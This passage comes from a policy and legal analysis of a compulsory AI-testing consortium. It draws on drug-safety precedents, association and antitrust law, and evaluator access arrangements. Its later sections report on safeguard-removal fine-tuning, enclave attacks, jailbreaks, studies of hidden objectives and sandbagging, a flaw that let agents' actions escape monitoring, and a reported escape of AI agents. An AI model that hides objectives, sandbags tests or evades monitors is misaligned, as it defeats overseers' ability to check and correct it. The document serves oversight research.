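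Talks over Xyrem, Jazz Pharmaceuticals' drug for narcolepsy, took longer. The FDA brought the companies together in January 2014 and gave up on a shared programme three years later. Jazz could point to a real danger, because criminals have used the drug to sedate victims and a badly designed programme could have let more of it be diverted to illegal use. But the FDA then approved a separate programme, which suggests that the companies had not needed a shared one to protect patients.

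Brand companies could also refuse to sell the samples that generic companies need to prove their copies work in the same way as the original drug. Some brands said that their safety restrictions prevented them from supplying any. By 2018 the FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from generic companies that could not get samples. Brand companies had some grounds for caution, since they might be sued if a competitor mishandled the drug, but the FDA had told them that supplying samples for approved studies would not break the safety rules.

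Congress addressed both tactics in December 2019 with the CREATES Act. A generic company that does not receive samples on reasonable commercial terms within 31 days can sue. For a drug with restricted distribution, it must also obtain FDA authorisation. The court can order the brand company to supply the samples and pay legal costs plus a penalty of up to its revenue from the drug during the delay. A penalty that large removes the profit from delaying, which a fixed fine might not do.

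The act also lets a generic company run its own comparable safety programme without first getting a waiver. The FDA can still require a shared programme if no separate one would be safe enough. Brand companies therefore lost their effective veto, but doctors and pharmacists may have to learn more than one system.

These cases suggest that if a new AI developer must join an existing consortium before it can sell anything, the established members could spend months discussing fees and confidentiality while the newcomer waits. The law should set a short deadline for admission and let the supervising agency test the newcomer's model if the members miss that deadline. It would help even more to deny members any say over when a competitor releases its model.

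A shared programme also creates a single point of failure. In December 2021 the makers of isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, moved their joint programme to a new website. The system broke down, and many patients could not get their prescriptions on time. One faulty testing platform could likewise delay every AI developer in a consortium.

### The opioid programme

Opioid makers had less reason to stall because their products were already on sale. In July 2012 the FDA approved a programme for long-acting opioid painkillers, run jointly by more than 20 companies. The companies paid independent educators to teach prescribers how to prevent addiction and overdoses among patients. The training was voluntary, and by early 2015 it had reached fewer than half of the 80,000 prescribers it was meant to reach by then.

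In 2020, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that the FDA could not tell whether its opioid programmes were reducing misuse and harm, partly because the data it received from manufacturers had serious limitations (*FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies: Uncertain Effectiveness in Addressing the Opioid Crisis*). The inspector general had made a similar complaint about the FDA's safety programmes in 2013.

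Better training may have helped some patients, but prescribing was also falling because of new medical guidelines, state laws and public alarm. To separate these causes, the FDA would have needed a comparison group from the start, for example by introducing the training in some regions before others. An AI law could require such a comparison to be planned before a consortium starts testing.

In September 2013, the FDA also ordered the makers of long-acting opioids to study the risks of long-term use, and the companies formed a consortium to do the work. A joint study made sense because addiction and overdose are risks of the whole class of drugs, and a single company might not have had enough patients to measure them. The FDA relied on two of the resulting studies when it required stronger warnings on opioid labels in July 2025, almost 12 years after the order. It was still seeking a controlled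 trial of the benefits and risks of long-term use.

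## Freedom of association and competition law

Unlike REACH, a compulsory AI consortium would require companies to join an organisation. Developers could object that the law forces them to associate with rivals and pay for opinions they reject, and their customers could object that the consortium is a cartel. Courts in the United States and Europe have heard both complaints from other trades, and AI subscribers have already brought a similar cartel complaint to a federal court in California.

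### Paying for tests and paying for speech

The US Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech includes the freedom to join an association or stay out of it. Much of the law on compulsory membership comes from cases about lawyers, because most states require them to join a state bar association. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), 21 lawyers complained that the bar had spent their dues on causes such as gun control and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The Court unanimously held that California could make lawyers join and could use their dues to regulate the profession and improve legal services. The bar could not spend an objector's dues on political causes unrelated to that work.

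Food producers later challenged compulsory payments for joint advertising. In *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott* (1997), the Court let the government charge Californian growers of peaches, plums and nectarines because the advertising was part of a scheme that already controlled much of how they sold their fruit. Four years later, in *United States v. United Foods*, it struck down a similar charge on mushroom producers because they otherwise competed freely and nearly all the money went on advertisements. United Foods wanted customers to think its mushrooms were better than other producers', so it was paying for a message that hurt its sales.

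In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), cattle owners had to pay a dollar a head, partly to fund the advertising campaign "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." The Court upheld the charge because the Agriculture Department controlled the message, which made the ads government speech. People cannot refuse to fund government speech just because they disagree with it.

*Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) went further in protecting objectors. Mark Janus worked for the state of Illinois and had to pay a union he had not joined about $45 a month for bargaining on his behalf. The Court ruled 5–4 that public-sector unions need an employee's consent before they collect such fees, because bargaining with a government over pay and budgets is itself political. It overruled a 1977 decision on which *Keller* had relied. Lower courts still follow *Keller*, since the Supreme Court has not overruled it, but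 some now apply it strictly. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit found that Louisiana's compulsory bar had acted outside its proper role, partly by posting general health advice on social media.

A fee that pays for testers and computers funds an activity rather than an opinion, so it looks much more like an inspection charge than like the fee for the mushroom advertisements. The table below applies the cases to an AI consortium's likely spending.

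| What the fee pays for | Likely result if a member objects |
|---|---|
| Testers, computing power and the design of tests | Lawful |
| Technical advice to the supervising agency about the tests | Probably lawful |
| A report on the results that the agency writes and publishes | Probably lawful, as government speech |
| Advertisements telling the public that AI is safe | Probably unlawful, unless the government controls the message |
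| Lobbying on copyright, energy or state AI laws | Unlawful without the member's agreement |

The content of a test could also raise First Amendment problems. A developer would have a much stronger case against a test that marked its model down for political opinions than against one that checked whether the model could help make a pathogen.

If 12 members split a $120 million budget equally and the consortium spends $2.4 million of it on lobbying, each member contributes $200,000 to that lobbying. Under *Keller*, a member that objected could recover its $200,000. If courts extended *Janus* to business associations, the consortium would need each member's consent before collecting the money. Either way, its accountants would have to classify every expense as political or technical, and members would sue over the borderline ones. Banning the consortium from lobbying would be simpler, and developers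 could still lobby through a separate voluntary association.

### A Belgian doctor and an Icelandic taxi driver

Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of association. In *Le Compte, Van Leuven and De Meyere v. Belgium* (1981), three doctors complained that they could not practise without joining the national medical order, which had suspended them. The European Court of Human Rights held that the order was not an "association" under Article 11. Parliament had created it, it kept the register of doctors and disciplined them to protect public health, and judges appointed by the Crown sat on most of its bodies. The doctors also remained free to form their own associations, and the Court would have objected if Belgium had stopped them.

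The Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Sigurjónsson v. Iceland* (1993). Sigurður Sigurjónsson received a taxi licence in 1984 after agreeing to join a drivers' association called Frami. He stopped paying his dues the next year, partly because he disagreed with Frami's aim of limiting the number of taxis, and he lost his licence in 1986. Iceland's supreme court ruled that no statute required him to join, and parliament then passed a law making membership compulsory.

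Frami did some public work, such as helping to ensure that drivers followed the rules. But its members had founded it under private law, chosen its aims and used it mainly to protect their own interests. The European court found that Iceland could have enforced drivers' duties without making every driver join, and that the requirement therefore violated Article 11.

A compulsory fee can still breach freedom of association even if the government doesn't require membership. In *Vörður Ólafsson v. Iceland* (2010), a builder had to pay a small tax on his turnover, which the state passed on to a federation of industries he had not joined. He disagreed with some of the federation's policies, including its support for joining the European Union. The court again found a breach, because the law barely specified how the federation should use the money and gave people like him no proper way to check.

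SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would resemble Frami more than the Belgian medical order if a European government simply made membership compulsory. The companies would have founded it, written its aims and chosen its first leaders. A government that wanted a stronger case would have to set up a new body or rewrite SAFA's constitution by statute.

### Germany's chambers of commerce

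In July 2017, the German Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge by two companies to their duty to belong to a local chamber of commerce and pay its fees. The court treated the duty as a limit on the companies' general freedom to act. In its view, the constitutional right of association protects private groups that people form by choice, and the chambers are public bodies created by statute.

The companies lost because the chambers advise the government on behalf of all local businesses and carry out tasks such as overseeing vocational training. The court thought a voluntary association would hear mainly from firms that chose to join and could afford to take part, and might not give officials a fair picture. But under the court's conditions, a chamber must report minority views instead of presenting the majority's opinion as everyone's, its elections must not permanently shut out smaller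 interests, and any member can sue if the chamber exceeds its legal task.

Members have used that right. In 2020 a single member's lawsuit led the Federal Administrative Court to order the chamber based in Münster to leave the national umbrella organisation, because the organisation had repeatedly made political statements outside the chambers' remit. The German parliament responded by turning the umbrella organisation into a public body that the local chambers must join, with tighter rules on what it may say.

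### Drafting a duty to join

These cases suggest how a legislature could write a duty that would survive in either legal system. The statute should define the consortium's task, such as testing for biological and cyber dangers, since Frami lost partly because it was free to choose its own aims. The statute should also bar the consortium from political campaigning. Thomas's plan would turn the Frontier Model Forum into a compulsory SRO, so any general advocacy by the Forum would have to move elsewhere.

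A public agency should approve the budget and check how the consortium spends it, which would answer the complaint in *Ólafsson*. In the United States, the same supervision would help rebut the claim that the government had delegated its power to a private body. Voting rules should give smaller developers a real chance to influence decisions. Reports to the government should include dissenting opinions, because officials need to know about disagreements over testing. For example, a developer that publishes its model weights may disagree with every closed-weight member about how to test such models.

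In *Sigurjónsson*, the European court asked whether the state could reach its goal without requiring membership, and none of this fully answers that question. Hassabis's plan would make developers submit models to a common tester without joining an association, and a court might consider that enough to meet the state's goal. A government could reply that testers need the members' own experts and a steady exchange of incident reports, and that developers are more likely to provide both if they help run the consortium. That argument is reasonable, but the government would need evidence for it.

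### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, governs what the consortium's members do together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so firms cannot defend them by showing benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

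On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that the companies made an agreement in public when Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay the day it came out, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their complaint traces the alleged coordination to July, when the leading laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

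The subscribers object to a private agreement made without the government. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). American courts protect such requests anyway, even when rivals make them together.

Anyone bringing an antitrust claim will have to prove that an agreement exists. Companies that separately decide to be more careful do not break the Sherman Act, and praising an essay does not commit a company to delaying a model. OpenAI did pause some training, but the law firm Holland & Knight connects that pause with the escape of OpenAI's own agents in July, which gives OpenAI an innocent explanation. But courts have sometimes inferred an agreement when one firm proposed a common plan and its rivals acted on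 it, knowing that each had received the same proposal. Private messages between the companies could be more important evidence than anything they posted.

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is still at an early stage. The court had not certified a class by 3 October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). SpaceXAI then tried to separate the claims against it from the rest and invoked arbitration. The subscribers opposed both moves (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to separate the claims. That ruling is procedural and does not decide whether the companies agreed to anything.

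The companies also face the opposite complaint. Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* that nonprofit groups asked a California state court in November to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control. The defendants include Meta and the four companies in *Buist*.

### Sharing a test and agreeing on a date

Engineers made the best-known attempt to defend a restraint of trade on safety grounds. Their professional society banned members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition in engineering was too dangerous. It reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that anyone who disagreed had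 to persuade Congress. The *Buist* plaintiffs make nearly the same argument about AI.

Holland & Knight distinguishes between an agreement to slow down together and an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. A court is much more likely to accept the second. Several activities that developers have discussed fall between the two.

| What developers agree on without a law behind them | Antitrust risk in the United States |
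|---|---|
| Sharing test questions, software flaws and incident reports | Low |
| Funding a common laboratory that gives each firm its own results | Low, if rivals do not see sensitive results |
| Publishing a common pass mark that each firm may ignore | Moderate, if the mark shuts out a competitor |
| Promising not to release any model that fails | High, though a court might accept a narrow rule |
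| Capping training or fixing release dates | Very high, and possibly illegal per se |

Even the low-risk activities can reveal commercially sensitive information. If a developer must submit a model 30 days before release, anyone who sees the submission learns roughly when a rival will launch. The testers should therefore withhold timetables and detailed scores from other members' commercial staff, much as trustees withhold sensitive data shared by European chemical companies.

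A common pass mark can be used to shut out competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to attend the deciding meeting and vote against plastic, and won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a plastic-pipe maker's award of damages. Closed-weight developers would face the same kind of claim if they packed a committee to write a test that open-weight models could not pass.

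### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories or to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

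Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, answered that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", a way for large companies to keep smaller rivals out. The Justice Department, which shares antitrust enforcement with the FTC, was more welcoming but also offered no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads its Antitrust Division, said existing law leaves room for safety work and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern.

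Woodward also pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which both agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. A legal briefing on Mondaq notes that the department was reportedly considering updated guidance, but none appears to have come out by mid-November. The 2014 statement covers AI flaws and attacks fairly well, but it does not address when competitors may agree to delay a product.

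A company can ask the department for a business review, in which officials say whether they would challenge a specific plan. The department has to see the details first, so the process suits a testing laboratory with a written constitution better than a loose series of talks. Companies can rely less on general guidance because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

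The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives firms that do joint research some protection from antitrust liability. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research, including prototype testing, under the rule of reason. Firms that notify the government of their venture also face only actual damages, rather than the triple damages that private plaintiffs can normally win.

The act does not protect agreements to restrict output, and it generally excludes agreements that stop members from doing other research of their own. Pooled testing could therefore qualify for protection, but a joint limit on training runs could not. A standards body can get similar protection if its procedures are open and balanced, but that protection does not extend to its member companies. This would matter to SAFA's founders if they invited few competitors to help write its standards.

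Felstead gives the best case for an exemption. Companies may avoid useful cooperation for fear of a lawsuit, even one they would probably win. He suspects this is why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models they had already released when they examined each other's work in 2025. Agreeing to pause after discovering a dangerous capability could be the most useful form of cooperation, but it carries the greatest legal risk. He suggests that Congress permit such pauses if they respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review. He would model the rules for sharing information on a 2015 law that exempted the exchange of cyber threat data from antitrust claims.

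*Buist* supports him on one point, that friendly statements from the FTC and the Justice Department do not stop customers or state governments from suing. A judge may find agency guidance persuasive, but only Congress can reliably remove the risk of such suits.

Officials from both parties' administrations oppose an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, says genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, also thinks existing laws can deal with dangerous products.

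Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts for their views for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Almost none wanted Congress to write an antitrust exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be enough. One warned that industries have often set anti-competitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

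Sceptics can cite the case of the American carmakers. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest manufacturers of using a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to delay the introduction of cleaner equipment. The companies settled without a trial, so no court decided whether they had done it. But the case shows how companies working together on safety could agree that none of them will introduce an improvement before the others.

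The opponents have the better argument on pooled testing, because existing law allows most of it and the 1990s research statute can limit damages. But Felstead is right that companies cannot agree to a binding pause today without legal risk. A compulsory scheme could avoid this problem by having a public agency stop a dangerous model, so that competitors would not have to agree among themselves.

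### What an order from the state changes

In 1940, California required raisin growers to hand over about 70% of their crop to a committee that controlled sales and kept prices up. A private agreement to do this would have been illegal. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the scheme because Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to stop a state from regulating its own economy.

A state cannot simply give private firms permission to form a cartel. California required wine producers to file prices that wholesalers had to follow. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that private firms are exempt from antitrust law only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how they carry it out. The wine scheme failed the second condition because no official checked whether the prices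 were reasonable.

*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) applied this to an official state board. Six of its eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. After dentists complained about cheap competition, the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court refused the board immunity because active members of the trade controlled it and no state official supervised the decision. A supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decisions, have power to veto or change them, and not work in the trade.

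If California created an AI consortium and gave developers control of its board, the state would have to review the board's important decisions properly. A rule that took effect only because an official failed to object in time would be open to an antitrust challenge. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), the Supreme Court rejected this kind of silent approval for insurance rates that state officials had barely checked. A board with a majority of independent members would be safer, though developers could still control it in practice if the independent members relied on them for technical advice.

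*Parker* concerns state laws. For a federal consortium, Congress could write an exemption into the statute. If it didn't, a court would have to decide whether the statute implicitly displaced the Sherman Act, which courts are reluctant to find.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer, without telling him why or letting him respond. Federal law required the exchange to regulate its members, but the Supreme Court let the dealer sue under antitrust law because the federal requirement did not extend to treating him this way. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court protected fixed brokerage commissions from antitrust challenge because the SEC had the power to review them and had used it.

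*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) set out the modern test for securities cases. Courts ask whether a regulator has authority over the conduct, whether it uses that authority, whether antitrust law would create conflicting demands, and whether the conduct is central to what the regulator oversees. A developer could use this reasoning if the Commerce Department approved a testing rule and a customer then sued the developer for following it. The reasoning would be of little help if members used a testing meeting to agree on launch dates, a subject the department had never considered.

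An express antitrust exemption would be safer than leaving the matter to judges. Congress could protect conduct that the agency has ordered or specifically approved, and state that antitrust law still applies to everything else. This would give members a reason to bring their plans to the agency before acting.

### The Italian match consortium

EU competition law, in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to slow AI research fits that description closely. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the agreement. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other technical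 cooperation, such as a common design for a tank filler neck.

Competition law gives professional bodies a little more freedom. In *Wouters* (2002), two Dutch lawyers wanted to work in partnership with accountants, but their compulsory bar association forbade it. The European Court of Justice held that competition law applied to the bar even though it was a public body, because practising lawyers made its rules. But the court found the ban lawful, since the bar could reasonably think it necessary to protect lawyers' independence and their clients' secrets.

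The court also said that such rules fall outside Article 101 if a government defines the public interest that the body must serve and keeps the final decision for itself, because the rules then count as the state's own. An AI consortium whose tests took effect only after a ministry had approved them would have a good chance of meeting this standard. If its members made the final decision, they would have to show that each restriction was necessary. In December 2023 the court narrowed this necessity defence by refusing it to agreements whose purpose is to restrict competition, so it would probably not help developers who had agreed on a slowdown.

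A law that makes firms join a consortium does not protect them from competition law. Italy set up the Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi (CIF), a consortium of match manufacturers, by royal decree in 1923. Manufacturers had to belong to it to sell matches in Italy, the state fixed the price, and a committee divided production among the members. In the 1990s, a German manufacturer complained that it could not distribute its matches properly in Italy, and the Italian competition authority investigated.

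CIF argued that its members had only done what Italian law required. In its 2003 judgment, the European Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must refuse to apply a national law that requires firms to break EU competition rules. Even with fixed prices, the members might have competed in other ways, and the Italian courts had to decide whether the law left room for that.

The court held that if the law had left the match makers no choice, the authority could not punish them for what they had done before its decision became final, but could punish them if they continued. If the law had only encouraged them or made the agreement easier, the authority could also fine them for past conduct, but should take the law into account when setting the amount.

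An American state can replace competition with regulation if it supervises the result, but an EU member state cannot order firms to break the EU's competition rules. If France or Germany required AI developers to join a consortium and the members then divided up computing power or agreed when to release models, any competition authority in the EU with jurisdiction over them could intervene. A consortium created by EU legislation would be safer from national authorities, because only the EU's own courts can declare that legislation invalid. Its members would still be liable under competition law for anything they agreed beyond what the legislation required.

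## Testing rivals' models without handing over the weights

A consortium that satisfies the courts may still fail if its members do not trust it with their models. Their greatest fear is that someone will steal the weights. A thief who copies them gets the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the owner cannot recall the copy. Weights are also easy to carry, since a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

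Removing the safeguards from a copy is also cheap. In *BadLlama*, Pranav Gade and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 retraining one of Meta's open-weight models until it stopped refusing harmful requests. The model kept its general abilities.

Even if a developer keeps its weights secret, a rival can copy some of its model's abilities by training another model on the model's answers, which is called distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers did this for less than $600 in a project called Alpaca. They used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to train a small Meta model, which, once trained, followed simple instructions much as OpenAI's did.

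A safety test of 10,000 questions, each asked five times, would produce 50,000 answers, nearly as many as Alpaca was trained on. Answers about pathogens would have little commercial use, but records of a model completing long programming tasks could help a rival a great deal. The consortium's testers should therefore keep the full answers away from other members' staff.

### What each kind of access reveals

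Black-box testers work only with a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box testers can also examine its weights and internal workings. The table compares these two arrangements with three others.

| Access | What testers can find | What they can miss | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Harmful answers that a user could get | Hidden abilities and the causes of bad behaviour | Testers see answers, and the developer may see the questions in its logs |
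| Queries with safeguards off | What the model itself can do | Whether the finished product is safe | Testers also see dangerous answers |
| White-box work on the developer's premises | Internal causes of behaviour | Faults outside the model | Testers see design secrets, and the developer can watch them work |
| Secure enclave | The result of an agreed test | Problems that need an open-ended search | Each side sees only what both agreed to release |
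| Evaluators embedded in the company | Faults in training, monitoring and internal use | Anything the company keeps out of their reach | Evaluators learn about the company as well as the model |

A black-box tester who gets a model to give instructions for a weapon has found a real fault, but a refusal is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a November 2026 paper by Anthropic that criticises tests based on single prompts. A model may refuse a question at first but answer it after the user reframes it several times. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that testers can often infer little from their results about other settings.

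Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared levels of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed quirks in the software that graded its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this training. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. Searches of the training data helped the successful teams, so the weights alone might not have been enough.

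Testers need to try a model with its safeguards on and with them off. Many products have filters that block dangerous questions before the model answers them. Testing with the filters on shows how well the filters work, but not what someone who stole the weights could do.

Testers may also need to train the model further. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the center said at the time that to make a reliable judgment it would need to test the final model and train it further itself. A developer can allow such training on its own computers without handing over the weights.

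Later research supports that request. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025) at Britain's AI Security Institute trained some models to underperform on tests. Black-box methods failed to identify a model that convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on one correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a sudden improvement did not prove that a model had underperformed on purpose.

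White-box testers can change a model's internal activity and watch the effect. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some cases. A tester with only query access could not have run that experiment. But white-box testers may also learn commercially valuable design secrets.

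A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The developer loads encrypted weights and the tester loads encrypted questions, after each has checked a signed report of the software that will run. The enclave then decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed results. OpenMined, a privacy nonprofit, has demonstrated this with Anthropic and the British institute, using a small public model in place of a secret one.

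Enclaves can also fail. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, so a consortium would still have to guard the building.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models without handing over weights, using black-box access with some filters relaxed. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic could not use tests that required the models' private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, which did not work with its tools.

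In Anthropic's main test, a version of Claude played the user in invented situations. The misuse scores were based on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as recipes for bombs, and a simple direct request was usually enough. The reasoning model o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best models or better. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Some models came to encourage simulated users who described delusions.

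OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, though they matched o3 in one jailbreak test after OpenAI corrected its automated grader's errors. On questions meant to expose invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but invented more facts.

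Neither company's tests support a ranking of the two. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text format built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also used Claude as the grader. It hid the models' names, but that would not remove any preference for answers written in Claude's style. OpenAI reused some attacks that people had devised against its own models, and these might have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

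A shared tester would have the same trouble unless each developer helped it adapt the tools, and the developer would learn something about the test by helping. The two companies showed each other their results before publication to catch misunderstandings, and a consortium could easily do the same. Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and would rather publish test materials for everyone to use. However, developers can then train on those materials.

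### What government testers receive

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Both agreements are voluntary. The British institute has similar arrangements.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of what early access can achieve. CAISI received an early look at ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and later attacked the released version. It found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to attackers. When it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. UK AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse.

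OpenAI gave outside testers of o3 early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) and the final release candidates, according to its answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). These terms were better than those for GPT-4, but OpenAI still decided whom to invite and when.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and their work computers never left the building.

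*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (Soni and Mehraj) reports that METR and Redwood found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Ordinary tests of the model could easily have missed this flaw because it was in the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose any such removals.

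Amodei and Altman promised much more in September. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve the whole text.

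On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model through rewards |
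| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data and unreleased models. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so its work cannot finish before March 2027. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. The September pledges have so far produced contracts and access but few published findings.

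The contracts are better than the summer's terms in one respect, because they let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, including how any deletions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may remove confidential information, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

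Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects to this and points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. These terms are reasonable for a pilot, but they fall well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised.

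Staff may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, a law that relied on embedded testers would need to specify what employees may tell them.

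Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work. It also already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a requirement Faculty would not meet.

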